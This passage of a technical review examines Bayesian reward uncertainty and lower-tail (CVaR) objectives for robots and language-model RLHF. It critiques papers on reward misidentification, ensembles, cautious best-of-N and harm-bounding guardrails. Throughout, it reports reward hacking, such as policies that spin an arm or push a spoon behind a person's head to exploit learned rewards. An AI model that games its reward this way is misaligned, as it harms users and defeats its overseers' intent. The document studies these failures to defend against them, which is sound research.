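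Izmailov and colleagues propose a prior that gives little variance to directions in which the training inputs don't vary, which makes their classifiers more accurate on corrupted images. In a reward model, the same prior would make an agent treat unfamiliar features as nearly harmless, because a prior standard deviation of 0.01 along an unseen direction gives a CVaR of only about −0.02 at α = 0.9. A classifier should ignore an irrelevant speck on the lens, but a robot doesn't yet have the data to tell whether a new feature is irrelevant.

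### Changed dynamics

When the dynamics change, the policy's old feature counts no longer apply, so someone has to run the policy again in the new environment or in a good simulator. The reward posterior stays the same. Bayesian IRL should keep the old transition probabilities in its likelihood because the demonstrator chose actions to suit the old environment.

A reward that was well determined under the old conditions may be uncertain under new ones. Suppose that pushing a trolley on the old floor sends it to bay A or bay B with equal probability, and the demonstrations show that a push is worth 2 on average but not how the value divides between the bays. Let d be the value of bay A minus the value of bay B, and suppose d is uniform on [−4, 4]. On the old floor, a push returns 2 on average whatever d is. On a new floor that sends the trolley to bay A 90% of the time, the average return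 is 2 + 0.4d, and CVaR at α = 0.9 drops from 2 to 0.56.

The bound reflects this change only if the reward depends on where the trolley ends up. If the model attaches the reward to the action of pushing, every hypothesis gives 2 on both floors, so the bound shows no uncertainty. Brown and colleagues mention a related advantage of rewards that depend only on the state, citing a 2017 proof by Fu and colleagues that only such rewards can be separated from the dynamics. Comparing a recording that ends in bay A with one that ends in bay B also helps, because it reveals d directly.

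Return relative to a demonstrator needs particular care here, because the demonstrator's feature counts also come from the old environment. A demonstrator who knew about the new floor might have acted differently. It is safer to compare the robot with a baseline policy that can run in the new environment, such as an existing controller.

This part of the argument relies on the mathematics rather than on experiments. The Reacher test moved the goal without changing the arm's mechanics, and the Lavaland test changed the terrain without changing how the agent moves.

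### When a feature stops tracking what people care about

The most difficult case is a feature that predicted people's preferences well in the data but stops doing so once the agent optimises it. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) deliberately produced this failure in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They trained reward networks on 52,326 synthetic comparisons per task, then trained policies on the learned rewards.

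| Task | Accuracy on held-out comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The low success rates come from the learned reward, not the optimiser. In the reaching task, the failed policy scored 45.0 under the learned reward and the successful one scored 3.4. The failed policy folds the arm and spins it very fast. Fast movement was slightly correlated with high reward in the training data, and optimising for this correlation produced speeds that no recording contained.

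Increasing the number of comparisons of the same kind from 780 to 52,326 raised success from 6% to 60% in the feeding task, but only from 4% to 10% in reaching and from 0% to 1% in scratching. Held-out accuracy predicted success poorly because the held-out comparisons came from the same kind of recordings as the training comparisons. Tien and colleagues also measured how far learned rewards for the feeding task were from the true reward, on a scale where 0 means equivalent. On the training data, a reward trained on noisy preferences was closer to the true reward than one trained on perfect preferences (0.136 against 0.165), but it was further away on the states that the trained policies visited (0.164 against 0.130).

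Each of these experiments used a single learned reward, so they don't show how a posterior would have performed. The feeding task suggests when one would help. In nearly all the recordings, the spoon approaches the mouth from the front, and the network learned to reward the signed difference between the spoon and mouth positions instead of the distance between them. The robot therefore moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head.

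Let x be the spoon's position relative to the mouth, negative in front and positive behind. Suppose x is the only feature, and thousands of comparisons have fixed its weight at 1 with a standard deviation of 0.01. At x = 3, behind the head, the learned reward is 3 with a standard deviation of 0.03, but the true reward is −3. The standard deviation is small even this far out because the data fixed the weight on x so precisely. The variance formula can reveal that a policy relies on features without data, but not that a familiar feature has moved beyond the range where the data apply.

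Adding the distance |x| as a second feature makes the reward ax − b|x|. In front of the mouth this equals (a + b)x, so the comparisons fix a + b at 1 but do not constrain a alone. If a is uniform between 0 and 1, the reward at x = 3 is uniform between −3 and 3, and its CVaR at α = 0.9 is −2.7. The reward at the mouth is 0 under every hypothesis, so a cautious robot would stop there.

Tien and colleagues found that, for a single learned reward, removing features that have no effect on the true reward generally improved performance. With a posterior, however, keeping an extra feature that varies together with another in the data can allow the bound to reflect the uncertainty that arises when the two no longer vary together. Each extra feature may also add spurious risks to the tail.

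Lavaland contains a test of the same idea. Two sensors both identify the terrain correctly during training, so the posterior can't determine which one the designer meant to rely on. At test time, one sensor reads lava as the target and the other reads it as grass. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' agent goes to the cell that both sensors identify as the target, while an agent that takes the reward literally may go to the lava. If both sensors misread lava as the target, they would not disagree and the bound would be high.

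Reward functions in the posterior can't disagree about a feature that all of them lack. When Tien and colleagues hid the information about where the food was, success in the feeding task fell from 97% to 4%. The robot still brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without that information, so the robot could have done the task if the reward had been right.

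A separate check for unfamiliar behaviour is therefore useful. Tien and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish the states and actions in the preference data from those of the finished policy, and used it to estimate the divergence between the two. Hiding the food information raised the estimate from 4.7 to 45.7. This check doesn't depend on the reward, so it can flag behaviour even when the reward posterior shows little uncertainty. But when they added the divergence to the training objective as a penalty, the policy learned to exploit the classifier too, and performance got worse. It is better to keep the check out of training and have a person compare the flagged behaviour with the demonstrations, then update the posterior.

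### Cautious bounds from theory

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* proves bounds for a closely related problem. Each hypothesis is a theory of the world that gives a probability that a proposed action will cause harm. A guardrail computes an upper bound on the true probability of harm and blocks the action if the bound is too high. The guardrail can do this for any action in any situation, including new ones, so the theorems could help with distribution shift, but how much depends on their conditions.

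The simpler theorem assumes independent observations from a fixed distribution, and a finite or countable list of theories that includes the true one with a prior above zero. The guardrail picks the theory with the largest product of posterior probability and harm probability, and uses that theory's harm probability as the bound. With enough data, the bound is at least the true harm probability, but the theorem doesn't give the amount of data needed.

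It also requires every theory on the list to predict a different distribution of observations, and this condition fails for an unseen hazard. Suppose two theories make identical predictions about everything in the data, so their posterior probabilities stay at 0.9 and 0.1. The first says that stepping on lava causes harm with probability 0.1, and the second says 0.5. Multiplying each theory's posterior by its harm probability gives 0.09 and 0.05, so the guardrail uses the first theory's estimate of 0.1. If the second theory is true, the bound is too low by a factor of five, and more data without lava will not correct it.

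The other result, which an earlier section used to choose α, doesn't have this problem. With probability at least 1−δ, the true theory's posterior never falls below δ times its prior, even if the observations aren't independent or don't come from a fixed distribution. The guardrail can therefore keep every theory whose posterior is at least δ times its prior, and use the highest harm probability among them. In the lava example with δ = 0.05, the floor for the second theory is 0.005, so both theories are kept and the bound is 0.5, as it should be.

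This guarantee still assumes that the true theory is on the list, so it can fail if that theory is missing, just as a reward can fail if it lacks the right feature. The harm signal may also fail. The paper describes an agent that reaches unusual states in which the system records no harm even though harm has occurred.

Even when the assumptions hold, the bound can't distinguish a new danger from a new opportunity. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that their cautious agent would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as readily as lava. Experience in familiar places never rules out the possibility that the new thing is bad, so the agent will keep avoiding it until someone tells the agent what it is or shows it an example.

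## Lower-tail methods for the reward models of language models

Tuning a language model on human preferences causes distribution shift, because the model learns to write responses unlike those that people compared. Several recent methods use uncertainty about the reward to limit the effects of this shift. Papers on these methods borrow terms such as "CVaR" and "worst case" from the work on robots and games, but often apply them to different quantities.

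### Tuning against a learned reward

Tuning usually begins with a reference model, which has already learned to imitate good answers. People compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns from the comparisons to give a score r(x, y) to any response y to a prompt x. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the policy π to maximise

$$\mathbb E_{x,\,y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\kappa\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

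The KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution of responses has drifted from the reference model's, and κ sets the strength of the penalty for drifting. (Papers usually write β for κ, but β already stands for the rationality parameter.) A simpler method, best-of-N sampling, leaves the model unchanged. It generates N responses and returns the one with the highest score.

Both methods search for high scores, so they also find responses that the reward model overrates. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) show this for best-of-N with a 3-billion-parameter model. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% by N = 512. On the harder reasoning tasks of BigBench-Hard, accuracy fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

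A whole response counts as one action here, so scoring a policy requires no planning. If the reward is linear in frozen features, r = w·φ, scoring a language model under sampled weights can take as little computation as scoring Atari policies did in Bayesian REX.

### Approximating the posterior

The most common approximation is an ensemble of separately trained reward models. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025) reports that ten models trained on the same data with the same settings gave widely varying scores to a single response. Ensembles are usually small because each member is a large network. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* calculates that with five members the estimated variance has a relative error of about 71%. With ten members, only one falls in the tail at α = 0.9.

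A Laplace approximation needs only one network. For weights on frozen features, the Gaussian it fits has a covariance Σ given by

$$\Sigma^{-1}=\Sigma_0^{-1}+\beta^2\sum_n p_n(1-p_n)\,z_nz_n^\top,$$

where Σ₀ is the prior covariance, zₙ is the difference between the features of the two responses in comparison n, and pₙ is the predicted probability of the rater's choice. Close calls, with pₙ near 0.5, are the most informative. The score of a response has variance φᵀΣφ, which takes about 4 million multiplications for 2,048 features. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, derive a similar Gaussian from classical large-sample statistics. Their model also estimates how reliable each rater is from characteristics such as age and education, and the covariance allows for errors in those estimates.

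*The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel et al., 2025) uses variational inference to fit a Gaussian with a separate variance for each weight and no covariances. Leaving out the covariances can hide the uncertainty that matters most under distribution shift. Suppose two features always moved together in the data, each weight has a prior standard deviation of 1, and the comparisons fix the sum of the two weights to within 0.01. The difference between the weights still has its prior standard deviation of 1.4, but the best-fitting Gaussian without covariances gives it a standard deviation of 0.014. If the two features later stop moving together, the approximation will be overconfident by a factor of 100.

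### Three objectives that share a vocabulary

| Objective | Quantity to maximise | What the tail contains |
|---|---|---|
| CVaR over rewards | $\mathrm{CVaR}_i\big[\mathbb E_{x,y}\,r_i(x,y)\big]$ | Reward hypotheses under which the whole policy does badly |
| Cautious scoring | $\mathbb E_{x,y}\big[\mathrm{CVaR}_i\,r_i(x,y)\big]$ | For each response separately, the hypotheses under which it does badly |
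| CVaR over responses | $\mathbb E_x\big[\mathrm{CVaR}_y\,r(x,y)\big]$ | The lowest-scoring responses under a single reward |

BROIL and PG-BROIL maximise CVaR over rewards. Cautious scoring often uses the minimum over an ensemble, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance, instead of CVaR.

Cautious scoring is always at least as cautious as CVaR over rewards at the same α. In its dual form, CVaR is the lowest average under any permitted reweighting of the hypotheses. Cautious scoring allows a different reweighting for each response, while CVaR over rewards applies one reweighting to all of them. The extra freedom can only lower the result:

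$$\mathbb E_{x,y}\big[\mathrm{CVaR}_i\,r_i(x,y)\big]\le\mathrm{CVaR}_i\big[\mathbb E_{x,y}\,r_i(x,y)\big].$$

Suppose one response scores 0 under reward A and 10 under reward B, and another scores 10 under A and 0 under B. A policy that gives each response half the time earns 5 whichever reward is true, because neither reward makes both responses bad. Cautious scoring, which takes each response's minimum, gives this policy 0. A bland response that scores 3 under both rewards therefore ranks above the policy under cautious scoring but below it under CVaR over rewards.

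The better answer depends on who bears the loss. If the two responses go to different users, one user gets 0 whichever reward is true. A developer who cares about the total may accept that, but it is harder to accept if the responses are medical advice.

The gap between the two objectives also depends on how errors are correlated across prompts. Suppose the scores on 100 prompts have independent errors, each with a standard deviation of 1. The average score then has a standard deviation of 0.1, so at α = 0.95 CVaR over rewards subtracts about 0.2 from it, while cautious scoring subtracts 2.06. If all the errors come from one wrong weight, such as the weight on answer length, both subtract 2.06. CVaR over rewards therefore mainly penalizes systematic errors.

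Both objectives also have the problem of the arbitrary zero point, which here can differ between prompts. It is therefore safer to first subtract each model's score for a reference response to the same prompt.

CVaR over responses addresses a different risk. Chaudhary and colleagues introduced it for language models in 2024 as risk-averse fine-tuning, which maximises the average score of the worst responses to each prompt. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) train one policy whose tail level the user can change after training. In a test of harmlessness with a 70-million-parameter model, the worst 20% of this policy's responses (α = 0.8 here) averaged 8.54, compared with 8.58 for a policy trained for that tail and −2.83 for the untuned model.

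These methods guard against sampling a low-reward response from the policy, but they assume the reward model is correct. If it scores flattery too highly, flattering responses stay out of the lower tail.

A tail objective can make reward errors matter more. In *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, Ni and Lai (2026) study CVaR over trajectories when an adversary can flip some of the preference labels, for reinforcement learning in general rather than language models. In their bound on total regret, the part due to flipped labels grows as 1/(1−α), while the leading part due to ordinary sampling noise grows as 1/√(1−α). At α = 0.95 these factors are 20 and 4.5. The method keeps a confidence set of rewards and, in order to explore, plans for the most favourable reward in the set.

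### One formula for cautious scores

*A Unifying Lens* derives the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty from a single formula. Imagine an adversary who replaces the posterior p over a response's reward with another distribution Q, to make the average reward as low as possible, but pays κ·KL(Q‖p) for the change. The adversary's best choice multiplies the probability of each reward value r by e^(−r/κ) and rescales. The resulting score, including the payment, is

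$$\tilde r=-\kappa\log\mathbb E_p\big[e^{-r/\kappa}\big].$$

This is the entropic risk that Javed and colleagues tried in PG-BROIL, with a = 1/κ, applied to one response at a time. The score approaches the mean as κ grows, because changes to the distribution are penalized more heavily, and approaches the minimum as κ goes to 0. If p is Gaussian, the score is exactly the mean minus σ²/(2κ).

The Gaussian version can be badly wrong when the reward models' scores fall into two clusters. For example, if eight models score a response at 2 and two score it at −2, the mean is 1.2.

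| κ | Exact formula | Mean minus variance/2κ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| 1 | −0.46 | −0.22 |
| 0.25 | −1.60 | −4.49 |

At κ = 0.25, the variance penalty gives a score far below the lowest of the ten. Even so, *A Unifying Lens* recommends the Gaussian version by default for small ensembles, because a small ensemble provides too little data to estimate the finer shape of the distribution. It suggests CVaR for heavy-tailed distributions.

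The paper also proposes using the κ of the tuning objective as the penalty constant, so that there is no separate constant to tune, but notes that the two serve different purposes and need not be equal. A second derivation averages over the posterior in a Bayesian model of optimal behaviour and gets κ log E[e^(r/κ)], which raises the score of an uncertain response. Bayesian averaging alone therefore doesn't justify pessimism. The justification has to be that optimisation selects for overrated responses.

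### Cautious best-of-N

Liu, Lu and Sun replaced the estimated reward in best-of-N with the lower end of its confidence interval. They fitted the reward to 42,306 comparisons from a dataset with 1,500 raters in 75 countries, then selected among responses to 805 prompts. A separate, larger reward model scored the selected responses.

| N | Highest estimate | Highest lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 253.0 | 254.7 |
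| 40 | 294.7 | 299.8 |
| 60 | 276.2 | 281.9 |
| 80 | 258.9 | 261.6 |
| 128 | 244.3 | 249.7 |

The lower bound does better at every N, by 0.7% to 2.2%. It also does better in 12 of 15 further comparisons in which both methods include another penalty, such as one on drifting from the reference model. Scores in both columns still fall after N = 40, so the lower bound reduces over-optimisation but does not stop it.

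The same paper miscalculates its intervals for comparing two responses. Liu and colleagues add the variances of the two scores because the responses come from different language models, but both scores use the same fitted weights, so their errors are correlated. The correct variance is that of w·(φ₁ − φ₂), which is small when the responses have similar features. The published intervals are therefore probably too wide in many cases, which would produce too many ties. In the paper's example comparison of two language models, wins outnumber losses by only six over 805 prompts.

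Yu and colleagues got much larger gains from a penalty on unfamiliar responses. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses, then subtracted a multiple of the network's prediction error from the score. The table gives accuracy at N = 512, where over-optimisation is worst.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
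| Penalty alone | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |
| Both | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |

The small network was trained only on GSM8K problems, yet the penalty helps on all three sets. On the two unfamiliar sets, the penalty works better without the reward model, whose scores must be misleading there. The prediction error measures how unusual a response is, not how much its reward could vary, so it isn't a reward posterior, and an excellent answer gets the same penalty as an equally unusual bad one.

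### Variance-aware training

Banerjee and colleagues use uncertainty to weight the penalty for drifting from the reference model. They replace the usual penalty for a response, log(π/π_ref), with σ² log(π/π_ref), where σ² is the variance of the response's score. Making a response more likely therefore adds a larger penalty when its score is more uncertain.

The paper gives the optimal policy as proportional to π_ref·exp(R/cσ²), where R is the estimated score and c is a constant. If scores were negative, this formula would favour the most uncertain responses. The exact solution subtracts another constant from R before dividing by σ², so adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the policy. The experiments optimise the objective directly instead of using the printed formula.

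In each of seven setups, the researchers trained 80 policies with the ordinary penalty and 80 with the new one, and estimated the risk that a policy would perform worse than the reference model. For GPT-2 with an ensemble of ten reward models, the risk fell from 0.29 to 0.05, with no significant change in mean reward. In the other six setups, which used Mistral-7B and a small Qwen model, the smallest reduction was from 0.48 to 0.41 and the largest was from 0.36 to 0.07.

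The six other setups are an easy test because their errors are much like those the theory assumes. A language model gives each response a range of scores. Training uses a random score from that range, and the midpoint is treated as the true score, so the errors average to zero and are unrelated across responses. Only the GPT-2 result, which treats a larger reward model's scores as the truth, allows for systematic errors.

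### A posterior for auditing a tuned model

The Alignment Auditor infers the reward that a tuned language model has learned to optimize. Bou and colleagues tuned language models to avoid toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the true reward. For each prompt, they paired a completion from the tuned model with one from the original model, treated the tuned model's completion as preferred, and inferred a posterior over linear rewards. They did this in five rounds, using new pairs in each round and the previous round's posterior as the prior.

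To check the result, Bou and colleagues retrained the original model on the posterior mean. With the round 1 posterior, the model hacked the reward. Its completions drifted off topic, repeated themselves or broke off, and it was more toxic than with later posteriors. With the posteriors from rounds 2 to 5, toxicity fell about as much as with the true classifier. A wide posterior was a useful warning here, although the later rounds also had more data, which would improve the mean anyway.

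The experiment doesn't show what a lower-tail objective would do, because every policy was trained on the mean. Maximising CVaR over the round 1 posterior would directly test whether caution can make up for missing data.

Two of the paper's supporting numbers are less impressive than they look. Five rounds of inference reduced the log-determinant of the covariance to −897, from −196 with a single round, but across 2,048 weights this makes the typical standard deviation only about 16% smaller. The paper also reports a correlation of 0.989 between the variance of a response's reward and the response's distance from the training data. For a linear reward with a Gaussian posterior, both quantities grow with the size of the feature vector, so a high correlation is largely a consequence of the model.

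### Errors that all the reward models share

An ensemble can only reveal errors on which its members disagree. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out the consequences for J judges whose errors have variance σ² and average correlation ρ. The error of their mean score has variance

$$\sigma^2\Big(\frac1J+\frac{J-1}{J}\rho\Big).$$

Adding judges shrinks the first term, but the second approaches σ²ρ. In the paper's tests, panels of four real judges were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. That implies a correlation of about 0.56, at which even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 1.8 independent ones. Part of this correlation may be an artefact, because the tests measured quality with another learned judge, whose errors look exactly like errors shared by all the judges on the panel.

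Disagreement between judges doesn't measure the error they share. If every judge overrates confident answers by the same amount, the scores are the same as they would be if confident answers really were that much better, so no calculation on the scores alone can distinguish the two cases. Taking the minimum or subtracting the variance therefore doesn't remove the error. A reward posterior has the same problem when every hypothesis in it lacks the same feature.

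Choosing the highest-scoring response then favors responses that the remaining error overrates. Under the paper's assumptions, the expected overstatement for the best of N responses is at most √(2 ln N) standard deviations of the ensemble's error, apart from any constant offset for the prompt. The bound is 2.6 standard deviations for best-of-32 and 3.5 for best-of-512.

Afrin and Shihab also compared ways of combining five judges in best-of-32 on 120 GSM8K problems. The plain mean selected a correct answer for 12 problems. The minimum, the variance penalty and a weighting based on the error covariances each did so for 13, and the best single judge for 9. No rule differed significantly from the mean. The test was weak because the small model that wrote the answers had produced a correct one for only 44 of the problems. Still, the results do not support choosing the cautious rules over simple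 averaging. Averaging all five judges beat using a single judge by 2.8 percentage points, averaged over the five judges.

### Conservative training that may backfire

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that starting from a more cautious policy can make later reward hacking worse. They tuned a 14-billion-parameter model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. A larger DPO coefficient keeps the policy closer to its reference. They then trained the model further on the mean score of three reward models, and measured reward hacking as the total amount by which the learned score outpaced true accuracy on GSM8K. This total was 31.1, 43.0 and 145.8 at coefficients of 0.31, 1.00 and 2.38.

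If this holds up, it undermines the common safety argument that a model starting close to familiar behaviour will exploit the reward model less. Disagreement between the three reward models also rose with the coefficient, from 1.80 to 2.09, even though the responses were closer to the reward models' training data, so closeness to that data was a poor guide to how reliable the scores were.

The evidence is thin, however. Three values fall into a perfect order by chance one time in six. The coefficient also set the strength of the drift penalty in the second stage, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the first stage. The gap between learned and true reward was negative for most of training, so the damage measure, which counts only positive gaps, leaves out most of the run.

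The proposed explanation is even weaker. Sahoo and colleagues argue that a high coefficient makes the policy's responses less varied, but the entropy they measured was almost the same in all three cases, at about 0.81 to 0.82. The proof in their appendix shows that entropy rises with the coefficient, which is the opposite of the proposition it is meant to support.

"Conservative" here means close to a reference model. The second stage maximised a mean score and ignored the lower tail, so the result isn't direct evidence against CVaR or cautious scoring. It is a reason to test the whole training sequence, since a later stage might undo the caution of an earlier one.

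### Whether the bounds have tested coverage

Among these language-model papers, only Liu, Lu and Sun test how often an interval for the reward contains the true value. They simulated comparisons from their own model, with three reward weights and between 200 and 600 comparisons. Nominal 95% intervals for four fixed prompt–response pairs contained the true reward between 91.7% and 95.3% of the time. The lower end of such an interval corresponds to VaR at α = 0.975, but the paper doesn't report how often the true reward fell below it. It also doesn't test coverage with human raters, whose true rewards are unknown.

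The test also fixes the response in advance, whereas best-of-N picks the response with the highest lower bound. If the responses are equally good and their errors are independent, the chance that the highest bound is above the true reward rises from 2.5% for one response to 40% for 20 and 96% for 128. Real errors are correlated through the shared weights, so the problem should be smaller. A guarantee that covers every possible response at once would avoid it, but with 2,048 weights the bound would have to be about 46 standard deviations below the estimate instead of 1.96. A correct Bayesian posterior needs no such correction, but its prior must also be right.

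Afrin and Shihab derive a bound on how much quality the search loses, and it remains valid after selection. The bound was too loose to be informative in all 855 real-data cases they tried. With 80 pairs of responses, the allowance for sampling error was about 0.61, while the variance being estimated was about 0.02. They calculate that a useful bound would need around 100,000 pairs. It would also need a trustworthy measure of quality, which is hard to find outside tasks with checkable answers. Two learned judges used as the standard had a rank correlation of 0.42 on maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

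The other checks concern different quantities. Bou and colleagues show that predicted preference probabilities match observed frequencies, which doesn't test a bound on reward. Ni and Lai report that their confidence sets maintained coverage under four simulated attacks, but those sets are for reward weights in general reinforcement learning. None of these papers tests the coverage of a lower bound on the reward of a whole language-model policy, at any tail level.
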